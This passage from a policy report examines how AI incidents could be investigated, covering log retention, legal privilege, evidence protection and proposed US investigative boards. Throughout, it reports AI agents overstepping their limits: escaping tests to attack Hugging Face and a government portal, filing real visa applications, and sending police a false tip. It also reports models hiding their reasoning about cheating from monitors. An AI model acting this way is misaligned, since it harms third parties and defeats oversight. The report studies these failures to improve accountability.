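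Some reasoning is hard to follow even if it is honest. The agents at OpenAI wrote in a clipped private jargon, and METR marked several passages whose meaning it could only guess. Training can also teach a model to hide its reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could have this effect without stopping the cheating.

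The chain of thought is still useful. AISI's researchers list its unreliability among the limits of their work, but they also say they could not have understood their incident without it. An investigator should probably use it to decide what to test, and then rely on the results of the reruns.

### How long to keep the logs

Many transcripts contain private information, such as medical questions, passwords, love letters and company accounts. Customers reasonably want developers to delete these transcripts, but an investigator may need them months later.

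| Rule | What the company keeps, and for how long |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for business customers, May 2025 | Inputs and outputs for 30 days |
| Anthropic, after detecting a breach of its usage policy | Up to two years |
| Zero-retention agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, for approved customers | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| Court order to OpenAI, May 2025 | ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, until further notice |

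The court order came from a copyright case in which The New York Times and other publishers argued that deleted chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT had copied their articles. A magistrate judge in New York told OpenAI to stop deleting chats. The order covered even conversations that users had erased themselves, but not those of customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices. The requirement to keep new chats ended that September.

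The order shows that a court can make a developer keep its logs, but it is a poor model for accident investigation because it preserved the private conversations of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. An investigator could ask for much less, such as the records of the agents involved in an incident and of similar runs around the same dates. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping everything for a short initial period, extending that period if something goes wrong, and keeping logs longer from the start when agents do risky work, such as spending a user's money.

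A short retention period works only if somebody notices the incident in time. Anthropic did not find its fourth break-in, from January 2026, until August. At OpenAI, about seven weeks passed between when an unauthorised message board was first seen and when the company discovered that agents had attacked Hugging Face. A thirty-day limit on those test records would have erased the earliest evidence in both cases. Airlines can manage with 25 hours of cockpit sound because people notice crashes immediately. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that the law specify what developers must preserve.

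Trade secrets are easier to deal with than privacy, at least for an official body that can read material in confidence. METR saw details that OpenAI kept out of METR's public report, such as how often OpenAI's test machines restarted. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts of their shared incident, while a larger group saw redacted versions.

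### Models with no central log

All these methods assume that a developer has the records. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model themselves, so the developer never sees a transcript. An investigator would depend for records on whoever ran the agent, the company that rented out the computers, and the victim. The person who ran the agent might have kept no records, or might have good reasons to destroy them. The investigator might also be unable to identify that person, as happened to Transluce's volunteers. GovAI's brief also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.

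Reruns, however, would be easier. The investigator could download the same weights and run them 10,000 times without anyone's permission, provided the investigator knew which version the agent had used, what instructions it had, and whether its operator had trained it further.

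## Legal privilege and protected evidence

After a serious AI incident, the developer's lawyers will probably try to control who sees the records. Legal privilege lets a company withhold material. Under evidence protection, an investigator receives the material, but other people can't use it against whoever supplied it. Any American developer can claim privilege today, but evidence protection exists only where legislators have created it, as they have for air and rail accidents.

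### How a company keeps its own inquiry private

*Attorney–client privilege* covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. It extends to experts whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. *Work product* is material prepared because of expected litigation. It is less protected, because the other side can obtain it by showing a substantial need and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

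Suppose hackers steal a company's customer records, and the company calls a law firm before a security company. The law firm hires the security experts under a contract stating that they work at the lawyers' direction. The experts report to the lawyers, who decide what to pass on. If customers sue, the company argues that the whole inquiry was legal work.

Lawyers now routinely direct security investigations. The security company CrowdStrike has said that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. OpenAI's lawyers brought in CrowdStrike after the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI later published a technical report.

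### Three reports that courts ordered companies to hand over

In July 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that a hacker had taken the personal data of 100 million customers. It hired a law firm the next day, and together they hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report.

In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank could not show that the report would have been different without the prospect of a lawsuit. Mandiant had been under contract to the bank since 2015 for almost the same services, and the bank had first paid Mandiant from a business budget. The bank had also given the report to its board and dozens of technical staff. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) adds that the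 report went to outside auditors and regulators.

The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument in Washington in 2021, after hackers obtained information about a former client and he sued. The firm had shared its consultants' report, which recommended security improvements, with its computer staff and the FBI. The judge decided that the firm had wanted the consultants' security expertise rather than legal advice, and had merely "papered" the arrangement using its attorneys.

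That July a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled against Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores. Its lawyers' contract with consultants suggested that the lawyers did not yet know whether anyone had broken into the company's computer systems, so the judge doubted that they were preparing for a lawsuit. The consultants had also worked alongside the company's technicians and sent their report straight to the company.

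Courts have upheld other companies' claims of privilege. After a data breach in 2013, Target ran one inquiry for the payment card industry and another for its lawyers, and a court protected the second. In 2021 a Maryland court let Marriott withhold an IBM report even though the report contained security recommendations. A company therefore can't be sure whether a judge will protect its investigation.

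### What the lawyers did next

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and regulators to learn how this uncertainty affects investigations. The interviews took place between 2020 and 2022 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. People were reluctant to be taped, so the researchers didn't record the interviews, but at least two of the three took part in each and one took notes. They later sent everyone they had interviewed a summary of their findings and asked for corrections.

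About half of the 23 lawyers normally told the experts not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One lawyer said he received written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, and none in at least 75% of cases since. A technical investigator estimated that lawyers asked his company for a formal report less than 5% of the time, because a report would have to document "all the screw ups".

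When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it heavily. One banned adjectives and adverbs. Several wanted no written recommendations, because a company that adopted three out of nine would look negligent if one of the other six could have stopped the next attack. Lawyers also hired experts who had never worked with the company, and sat in when those experts talked to its staff. One investigator complained that evidence could disappear while he waited for a lawyer to relay his questions.

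Companies were most likely to get a full report when there was little in it to embarrass them. They often had no written account of their worst failures, from which they had the most to learn. Many of the lawyers thought a spoken briefing was enough, but investigators pointed out that staff leave and that a list of 7,000 network addresses can't be read out over the phone.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are. They found their interviewees partly through recommendations and did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. But the lawyers they did interview were describing their own conduct, and few had an obvious reason to make it sound worse than it was.

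An AI developer's lawyers would have the same reasons to discourage a written account of why an agent escaped from a test. They would find it harder to hide what the company knew beforehand. Courts rarely protect routine security audits done before a breach, so the other side could probably obtain a developer's earlier safety tests too. One lawyer in the study responded to that risk by telling consultants to leave an alarming assessment of a client's security as a draft.

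### What a subpoena can reach

A company can't make a fact secret by telling it to a lawyer. An investigator with subpoena power could ask an engineer when she saw an alert and what she did about it, but not what she told the company's lawyer. The investigator could also demand the logs, the agents' transcripts and the messages staff sent one another at the time. Copying a lawyer into those messages would not automatically make them privileged.

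Investigators can't use a subpoena to get a report that nobody wrote or to force people to incriminate themselves. American companies, however, unlike their employees, have no right to silence.

Even a company that wants to help may withhold privileged documents, because some courts treat the privilege as lost once a document is shown to one government agency, and customers who are suing can then demand it too. Congress passed a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats and a 2022 law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, both of which let companies keep the privilege when they use the official channels. Schwarcz and colleagues consider both laws too narrow to solve the problem, since each covers only certain information sent to certain offices.

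Companies also have some reason to worry about where their information ends up. One lawyer told the researchers that some agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, often ask for anything a company has shared with another part of the government. After hackers broke into the law firm Covington & Burling, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went to court to find out which clients the hackers had affected. Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) call the SEC's action a departure from the government's traditional treatment of hacking victims.

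For AI, the hardest disputes may concern reruns of the model. If a developer's lawyers order engineers to run the model 100 more times, the results might be protected as work product. After a cyberattack, people suing the company can rarely show a substantial need for an expert's protected analysis, because they can get the logs and analyse them themselves. But if only the AI developer has the model's weights, outsiders can't repeat the runs, so a judge might decide that they have a substantial need for the results. An official investigator who could order new runs would avoid this dispute.

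### Keeping accident reports out of American courts

The American form of evidence protection began on the railways. An act of 6 May 1910 (U.S. Congress, 1910) required railways to report their accidents monthly, under oath, with their causes. It also let the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, investigate serious accidents, summon witnesses and publish its findings. In return, nobody could use the railways' reports or the commission's "for any purpose" in a suit for damages. This ban remains in the U.S. Code as *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*.

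The Air Commerce Act of 1926 did not bar the use of accident findings in lawsuits, and this led to secrecy. According to *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018), an article by a Justice Department lawyer who handles aviation lawsuits, the Commerce Department published a few full crash reports but stopped after the industry objected. Officials feared that passengers' lawyers would use the findings to bankrupt airlines and manufacturers.

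At a conference in Chicago in 1930, the department's aviation lawyer, Elmer Kintz, said that if the department disclosed the cause of a crash to everyone who asked, it would be appearing in lawsuits "from now until doomsday". He also thought pilots would stop talking to investigators for fear of losing their jobs. Other delegates replied that coroners gave out such facts without trouble.

The following year an airliner crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. Officials issued contradictory explanations, then took that type of aircraft out of passenger service without telling the public why. When Congress ended the secrecy in 1934, it kept the department's reports out of court as a compromise. In *Yanick v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1961), a judge called the later version of this provision "almost identical" to the railway one. The aviation provision is now section 1154(b) of title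 49 of the U.S. Code, which bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages.

Judges have applied the words less literally. In the 1960s two appeals courts decided that Congress had meant to exclude only the investigators' views on the probable cause. The NTSB accepts this distinction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, a "Board accident report", which contains the board's conclusions, is inadmissible, but a "factual accident report" by its investigators can go before a jury.

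The distinction became harder to apply when the board began combining facts and conclusions in one document. In 2018 a Louisiana court struck out a combined report on a helicopter accident, including the factual pages. In an earlier case about the sinking of a fishing boat off New Jersey, which killed six people, a judge barred an expert from using anything in the board's report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* covers a similar ruling in Washington State. The families of a couple killed in a Mississippi plane crash offered to reword their complaint to repeat the board's findings without naming the board. The judge refused, saying that the passive voice "may obscure who made the determination" but did not change where it came from.

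Lawyers can still get the underlying facts. Companies that join an NTSB investigation sign a form acknowledging that what they learn may later reach a court.

The American rule that keeps the NTSB's opinions from juries protects witnesses less than it may seem to. It helps investigators stay out of other people's lawsuits, but it applies only to suits for damages, not to prosecutions. The board also normally publishes transcripts or summaries of its interviews, so a mechanic who admits a mistake to investigators can expect the airline's lawyers to read about it.

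### What Annex 13 protects instead

The international rules for air accidents focus on protecting witnesses. Under Annex 13, the investigating country may not release certain records for any purpose other than the investigation. These include statements to investigators, cockpit recordings, private medical information and the investigators' analysis before it appears in the final report.

A court or other authority chosen by the country may release a protected record if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and to future ones, at home and abroad. If somebody wants the record for legal proceedings, the authority must first be satisfied that an important fact cannot be settled without it. It then considers, among other things, why the record exists, whether the people concerned have consented, and whether the record suggests gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime.

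The European Union put a similar test into law in Regulation 996/2010, which covers witness statements, investigators' notes, draft reports and cockpit recordings. Member countries may further limit when their courts can release these records. Britain was still a member when the High Court in London had to apply the regulation.

On 22 August 2015 a vintage jet fighter crashed onto a busy road during an air show at Shoreham, on the south coast of England, and killed eleven men. The pilot survived and spoke to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Sussex Police, who were considering a manslaughter charge, asked a court for three kinds of material that the investigators held.

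| What the police wanted | Decision in September 2016 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's statements | Refused | Releasing them would discourage people from speaking frankly to investigators in future |
| Film from cameras in the cockpit | Released | The film was valuable evidence that the police could not get elsewhere, and the law had not required anyone to make it |
| Results of the investigators' tests and experiments | Refused | The police could commission their own |

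Prosecutors used the film at the pilot's trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2019. The ruling shows that a court can separate what a person told investigators from what a camera recorded. Most of the records in an AI incident would be closer to the film. A developer's machines produce transcripts whether or not an investigator ever arrives, so nobody needs a promise of secrecy to create them. (A developer might keep fewer of them if it expected them to end up in court, which is a reason to make keeping them compulsory.)

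### An incident at a frontier developer

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test. An engineer had warned in writing that the test machines could reach the internet, but an executive went ahead to meet a launch date. The hospital sues the developer, and prosecutors open an inquiry. An investigator arrives with the NTSB's subpoena power and the protections of Annex 13.

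| Evidence | Can the developer withhold it from the investigator? | Can the hospital or prosecutors use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcripts and the network logs | No | Yes, if they get them from the developer |
| The engineer's written warning | No | Yes, from the developer |
| The executive's request for legal advice about the test | Yes | No, unless the executive wanted help to commit a crime or fraud |
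| A consultant's report for the developer's lawyers | Perhaps | Perhaps: a judge would ask why the consultant wrote it |
| The engineer's interview with the investigator | No, the investigator already has it | Only if a court orders its release, but they can question the engineer themselves |
| The investigator's conclusions | No | Everyone can read them, but the hospital can't use them to prove its case |

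If a developer's shares are publicly traded, protection for what it tells an investigator would not cover what it tells the stock market. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule giving listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. Early explanations are often wrong. Anthropic, for example, took about two months to withdraw its first account of why its models had attacked real companies. If a listed company made the same honest mistake, its shareholders might sue, so its lawyers would probably advise it to say as little as possible.

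The engineer's position is harder if she could be prosecuted. In Britain, rail inspectors can require her to answer because her statement doesn't automatically go to the police. An American investigator could compel her to answer incriminating questions only if the government promised not to use her answers, or anything it found because of them, to prosecute her. Prosecutors might object, since they would later have to show that their evidence came from other sources.

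### How much protection to offer

Legislators could give a developer anything from complete immunity to nothing at all.

| Protection | What the developer would gain | What others would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nobody could sue or prosecute it over an incident it reported | Victims would lose compensation, and a reckless company could escape punishment by confessing |
| Bar on court use | The investigator's conclusions would stay out of lawsuits | Victims would have to prove the cause with their own experts |
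| Limited safe harbour for early reports | A prompt and honest report would bring a smaller penalty, or none | The regulator would give up some penalties |
| No protection | Nothing | The investigator would probably learn less, and learn it later |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties or lawsuits, and asks for clearer protections. Companies would prefer less liability whether or not it made anyone safer, but independent researchers have raised the same concern. Wei and Heim note that fear of fines can stop companies from reporting to a regulator, and suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible.

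That concern justifies much less than full immunity. None of the British or American accident investigators can offer a company full immunity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses one proposed framework for AI and treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as its backstop. Without liability, a developer would have less reason to prevent incidents.

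A limited safe harbour looks more promising. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours in a pilot to encourage candid, early reports.

American pilots who break a rule by accident have long been able to report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it normally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. An AI version could waive penalties for a late or mistaken first report, or for a minor breach that the developer disclosed itself, while leaving the hospital free to sue.

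Schwarcz and colleagues propose a different exchange for cyberattacks. A company's documents about its response to a breach would be privileged whether or not it had hired a lawyer, and it could share them with insurers and regulators without losing the privilege. In return, it would have to publish standard facts about what happened. If the same rules covered AI incidents, companies would have one less reason to avoid written reports, and the hospital would still learn how the agent got in. But the company would choose and prepare the facts, and could leave out important ones, as Cruise did when it omitted from its crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An independent investigator could check the company's account.

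### Reckless decisions

No-blame investigation is easiest to defend when somebody made an honest mistake. The engineer in the example might have missed an alert at three in the morning, and other companies could learn from her account. Many people would see no reason to protect the executive, who made a commercial decision after reading a warning. They might also suspect that a developer would welcome a no-blame inquiry because it sounds like an official finding that nobody was to blame.

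Defenders of these inquiries reply that courts can still get the facts from their original source. The hospital's lawyers can demand the written warning from the developer and question the executive under oath. Prosecutors can get a warrant for his messages. Neither can use the investigator's conclusions in place of this evidence, but both can learn from the published report which documents to ask for.

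This reply is convincing as long as the original evidence still exists. If the developer has deleted the logs, or the investigator has the only copy, a bar on court use could leave the hospital with no evidence. Legislators could solve most of this problem by requiring developers to preserve the evidence and investigators to return or share anything they didn't create themselves. In exceptional cases, a judge could apply the test from Annex 13, which takes gross negligence into account.

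Conversations are more difficult. If the executive wrote nothing down and told the engineer in person to ignore the problem, the engineer can still repeat that to a court, because the protection covers only her interview with the investigator. The court loses evidence only if she would tell the investigator but not a judge. In that case, without the protection, she might have told nobody, and other developers would not have learned why the test went ahead.

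The executive's interview would be protected too, which the hospital's patients might find hard to accept. But he would be unlikely to admit much if he knew prosecutors would read it. Prosecutors could still use the engineer's testimony, the launch schedule and the executive's messages against him.

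## Reporting laws and proposals for an AI investigator

California and the European Union already had rules on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the attack showed that such rules achieve little by themselves.

### What the reporting rules required

California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to report some incidents. According to GovAI, state officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not reach the law's reporting threshold. On that reading, a developer would not have to tell the state if some 700 of its agents joined an attack on another company.

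OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident, or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. A company can meet a duty to report by sending its own account of what happened. Letting an outsider read the logs, question the staff and rerun the model is a much bigger obligation, and OpenAI voluntarily accepted part of it.

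Reporting duties still have some value on their own, as the prosecution of Cruise showed. But a reporting deadline can't help with an incident that the company hasn't noticed. In July 2026, an Anthropic model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so even a 24-hour deadline would have saved only a few days.

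A deadline would have helped more in Australia. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, did not tell his government until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox. Johnson (2026) reported these dates in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*.

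### The White House demands disclosure

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

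The next day the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Companies may comply anyway, since few developers would want to annoy the White House, but the demand gives them little idea of what they must report or what happens if they don't.

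At its first formal meeting, a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for developers to report incidents. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. It makes sense to call defence and intelligence officials if an AI agent gets into a government network, but they would be less suitable as no-blame investigators, because their own departments use AI and an engineer might reasonably wonder who else would read her account.

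The day after that meeting, three federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises companies to limit what agents can reach, to collect and keep evidence, to tell affected parties and to notify the government. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. A company that did all this would have most of the records an investigator needs. But it would still be investigating itself, and companies are free to ignore the guidance.

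In November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without losing legal privilege, was then close to expiring. Its expiry would give companies' lawyers another reason to advise against sharing. The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent.

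### What counts as an incident

Wei and Heim found that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The federal guidance now defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

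Two senators have proposed other definitions. Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wants a board to review hacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which distinguishes safety incidents from security incidents. A safety incident materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. A security incident makes it easier to extract information about an AI system without permission, or to manipulate the system to undermine its security or that of a neighbouring system.

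The definitions would probably treat the same events quite differently.

| Event | A control incident under the federal guidance? | Could Markey's board review it? | An incident under Warner's bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Only if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure | Perhaps a safety incident, if stolen data counts as endangered property |
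| Anthropic's model files visa applications | Probably | Doubtful, because it used a federal website but did not hack it | Probably not |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | Probably | Doubtful | Perhaps a safety incident |
| An attacker's hidden instructions make an office assistant reveal confidential data | No, because somebody directed the agent to do it | Only if it affected a federal system or critical infrastructure | Yes, a security incident |

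It would be odd if an investigator created in response to the Hugging Face attack could not investigate it. Classifying AI itself as critical infrastructure would be one way to avoid this. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that recommended doing so, with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in the lead.

A simpler solution would be to define reportable incidents broadly and give the investigator some discretion over which to investigate, as the Dutch Safety Board has. An AI board might have to investigate any incident in which agents caused serious harm or broke into somebody else's systems, and could choose to investigate near misses that other developers seemed likely to learn from.

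The law would also have to cover unreleased models. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research to design a compulsory system for AI, but the system covers only incidents after deployment. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test ran on an internal research model.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

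GovAI published its recommendations on 18 September 2026, after the worst of the summer's incidents had become public. It pointed out that the public had learned of these incidents from outside researchers, AI companies, the victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The right-hand column below shows how each recommendation would apply to the Hugging Face attack.

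| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI might have had to report in May, when an agent reached the internet without permission |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The law would have applied even though the attack began in a test |
| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI could not have declined to have one |
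| Make agents easier to trace | Hugging Face might have known whose agents they were on 13 July instead of 20 July |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | OpenAI might have copied the agents' message board before replacing the software on 6 July |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to lose by reporting the alerts of June and early July |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | Somebody outside OpenAI would have checked that its new monitoring works |

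The first recommendation might have made the most difference, because it could have brought in outsiders before the attack. It could also produce an enormous number of reports. AI companies had tens of thousands of incidents in 2026, most with no known outside harm, and a law that made every one reportable would make the few that mattered hard to find. The federal guidance leaves severity scores for future work, but a reporting law would need something like them from the start.

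Legislators could meet the third recommendation by creating a public investigator or by requiring the developer to hire a private one. Hiring a private investigator would be quicker and cheaper, but one who wants to be hired again has the same reason as METR to worry about writing a harsh report. Having a public body choose the investigator and set the questions would remove much of that pressure, even if private experts did the work.

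### The bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists four more sponsors from both parties and traces the text to a much longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan had published seven weeks earlier. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

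The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most advanced models and to report serious safety incidents to the federal government. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop. A violation could cost up to $20 million a day, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*, from Lieu's office. Moran said a House reporting bill would give the government "the information needed to act quickly," as quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Acting quickly is a good reason to require reports, but an official trying to stop an attack needs different information from an investigator who will spend months studying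 its causes.

Audits and accident investigations also have different purposes. An auditor checks whether a developer does what it has promised or what the rules require, while an investigator starts with something that went wrong and may find that everybody followed the rules. The auditor may even have contributed to the accident by approving the safeguards that failed.

On 8 September, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts wanted a new federal investigative agency. One of them argued that "luck is no substitute for the law". Markey's bill for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations followed later that month. On 18 November, DiMolfetta reported the bipartisan proposal for a cyber and AI review board, which also included safeguards for AI agents that the government uses and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies.

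Markey and Warner would both create boards, but only Markey's would investigate accidents.

| | Markey's board | Warner's board |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Review hacks by AI agents, near misses and gaps in federal oversight | Work out how to test for dangerous capabilities, and recommend good practice |
| Place in government | Coordinates with the Commerce Secretary | Inside NIST |
| Members | Five, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party | Chosen by five senior officials, plus outside experts, some of them from AI developers |
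| Terms | Five years | Up to three years, renewable once |
| How it would get information | It could subpoena witnesses | The Director of National Intelligence would give it information about cyber threats |

Markey's design closely follows the NTSB's. The board would be separate from regulators, would not assign legal fault or liability, and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists. Courts would probably give its members no more protection from dismissal than NTSB members, because the board, like the NTSB, could issue subpoenas. Its link to the Commerce Secretary is slightly awkward, because the board would look for gaps in federal oversight and NIST is part of the secretary's department.

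Warner's bill is weaker on investigation but has two useful ideas. Companies could voluntarily report incidents to NIST, which would identify causal factors and add suitable cases to a public database. The reports would be exempt from public-records requests, and submitting one would not waive legal privilege. That would remove one of the main reasons lawyers give for withholding documents from the government. But NIST would depend on what companies volunteered, and would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident.

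The other idea is to require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. A company that refused would have seven days to comply after a warning, and then face fines of at least $100,000 a day. An investigator would want that power, but as written it applies only to models that developers put on the market, so the NSA would never have received the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

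The subpoena power Markey proposed and the protection for shared information Warner proposed would work better in one law than in two. Any such law also needs to provide reliable funding, which the Chemical Safety Board lacked from the start.

### A new board or an old one

Congress could give the work to an existing body instead. The NTSB already has subpoena power, a tested party system and some experience investigating software, from the Tempe crash. But few people there understand large language models, and its workload already stretches its staff. An AI office inside the NTSB could probably start sooner than a new agency, and its staff could help with automated cars in quiet years. It would, however, have to compete with air crash investigations for money and attention.

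NIST knows far more about AI, but it helped write the federal guidance, and under Warner's bill it would host the board that recommends good practice. If a developer followed that advice and its agents escaped anyway, NIST would be reviewing advice it had helped produce. Britain's AI Security Institute would have the same difficulty whenever one of its own tests was involved, as happened in July.

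*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) also proposes a temporary body, a bipartisan commission with members from government and industry, and cites the commissions that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. It would work out what the government's role in AI should be, which is a broader task than explaining one incident. One risk is that it would end like the financial crisis commission, whose members split largely along party lines and then disbanded. But it could recommend a permanent investigator, as Lord Cullen's inquiry did for British railways.

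Congress could also investigate itself the failures of AI systems. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. In December House Democrats signalled that they planned to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Committees can hold hearings quickly and, with a majority's support, subpoena documents that companies won't provide voluntarily. They are less good at reading a million transcripts, and witnesses who expect hostile questioning on television will bring lawyers.

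### Finding people who don't work for the developers

Frontier developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and pay them far more than a government agency could. Investigators hired from this group will often have worked for the company under investigation, or hope to work for it later. The same problem came up when Congress considered the Cyber Safety Review Board's future in 2024. The Washington Times (2024) explained that conflicts of interest would be hard to eliminate because security experts move between government and industry, and the government is a client of the leading firms.

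Warner proposes appointing some experts from developers and controlling their conflicts of interest. Members would have to disclose their financial ties publicly and could not vote on anything that would directly and materially benefit them or their employer. These rules may be enough for a board that writes general advice, but in an investigation of one company, they would let people from rival companies help decide what it had done wrong.

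The NTSB's arrangement seems safer. Company experts would help establish the facts, and the board's own staff would write the conclusions. Engineers from a rival developer would be especially useful because they would know which logs ought to exist and notice if any were missing. They would also be tempted to learn how the other company trains its models. An AI engineer might learn a valuable training method during an investigation and use it at her own company, whereas an aircraft manufacturer couldn't learn enough in a week at a crash site to build a rival's wing. To limit this risk, the board could let rivals examine the agents' transcripts and the security settings but show the training records only to its own staff.

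It would therefore need at least a few permanent specialists of its own. METR's use of AI systems to read transcripts suggests that a small staff could review a lot of evidence, provided someone competent checks the results.

### Evidence in another country

The breach at Services Australia involved an American company's agents and an Australian government website. Australia had the victim's records, but OpenAI had the transcripts and the model, so an Australian government investigation would have needed OpenAI's cooperation or help from American officials to get most of the evidence. An American board of the kind Markey proposes might have had no jurisdiction, since the agents had not broken into an American system.

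In aviation, Annex 13 sets out in advance who investigates an accident and who must be invited to take part. AI has no equivalent, and copying the rules would take some thought because it isn't obvious where an AI accident happens. An agent may run in one country, act for a customer in a second, and damage a server in a third. One reasonable rule would let the country where the harm occurred open the investigation, and require the developer's home country to secure the logs and send someone who can obtain them. The developer could then keep the weights in its home country and run the tests the foreign investigators asked for.

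Governments can begin without a treaty. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic agreed on who could read the full transcripts of their shared incident, and two national investigators could make a similar agreement. They could also publish an address for urgent reports, so that the next warning doesn't go to a general inbox.

### The case against a separate body

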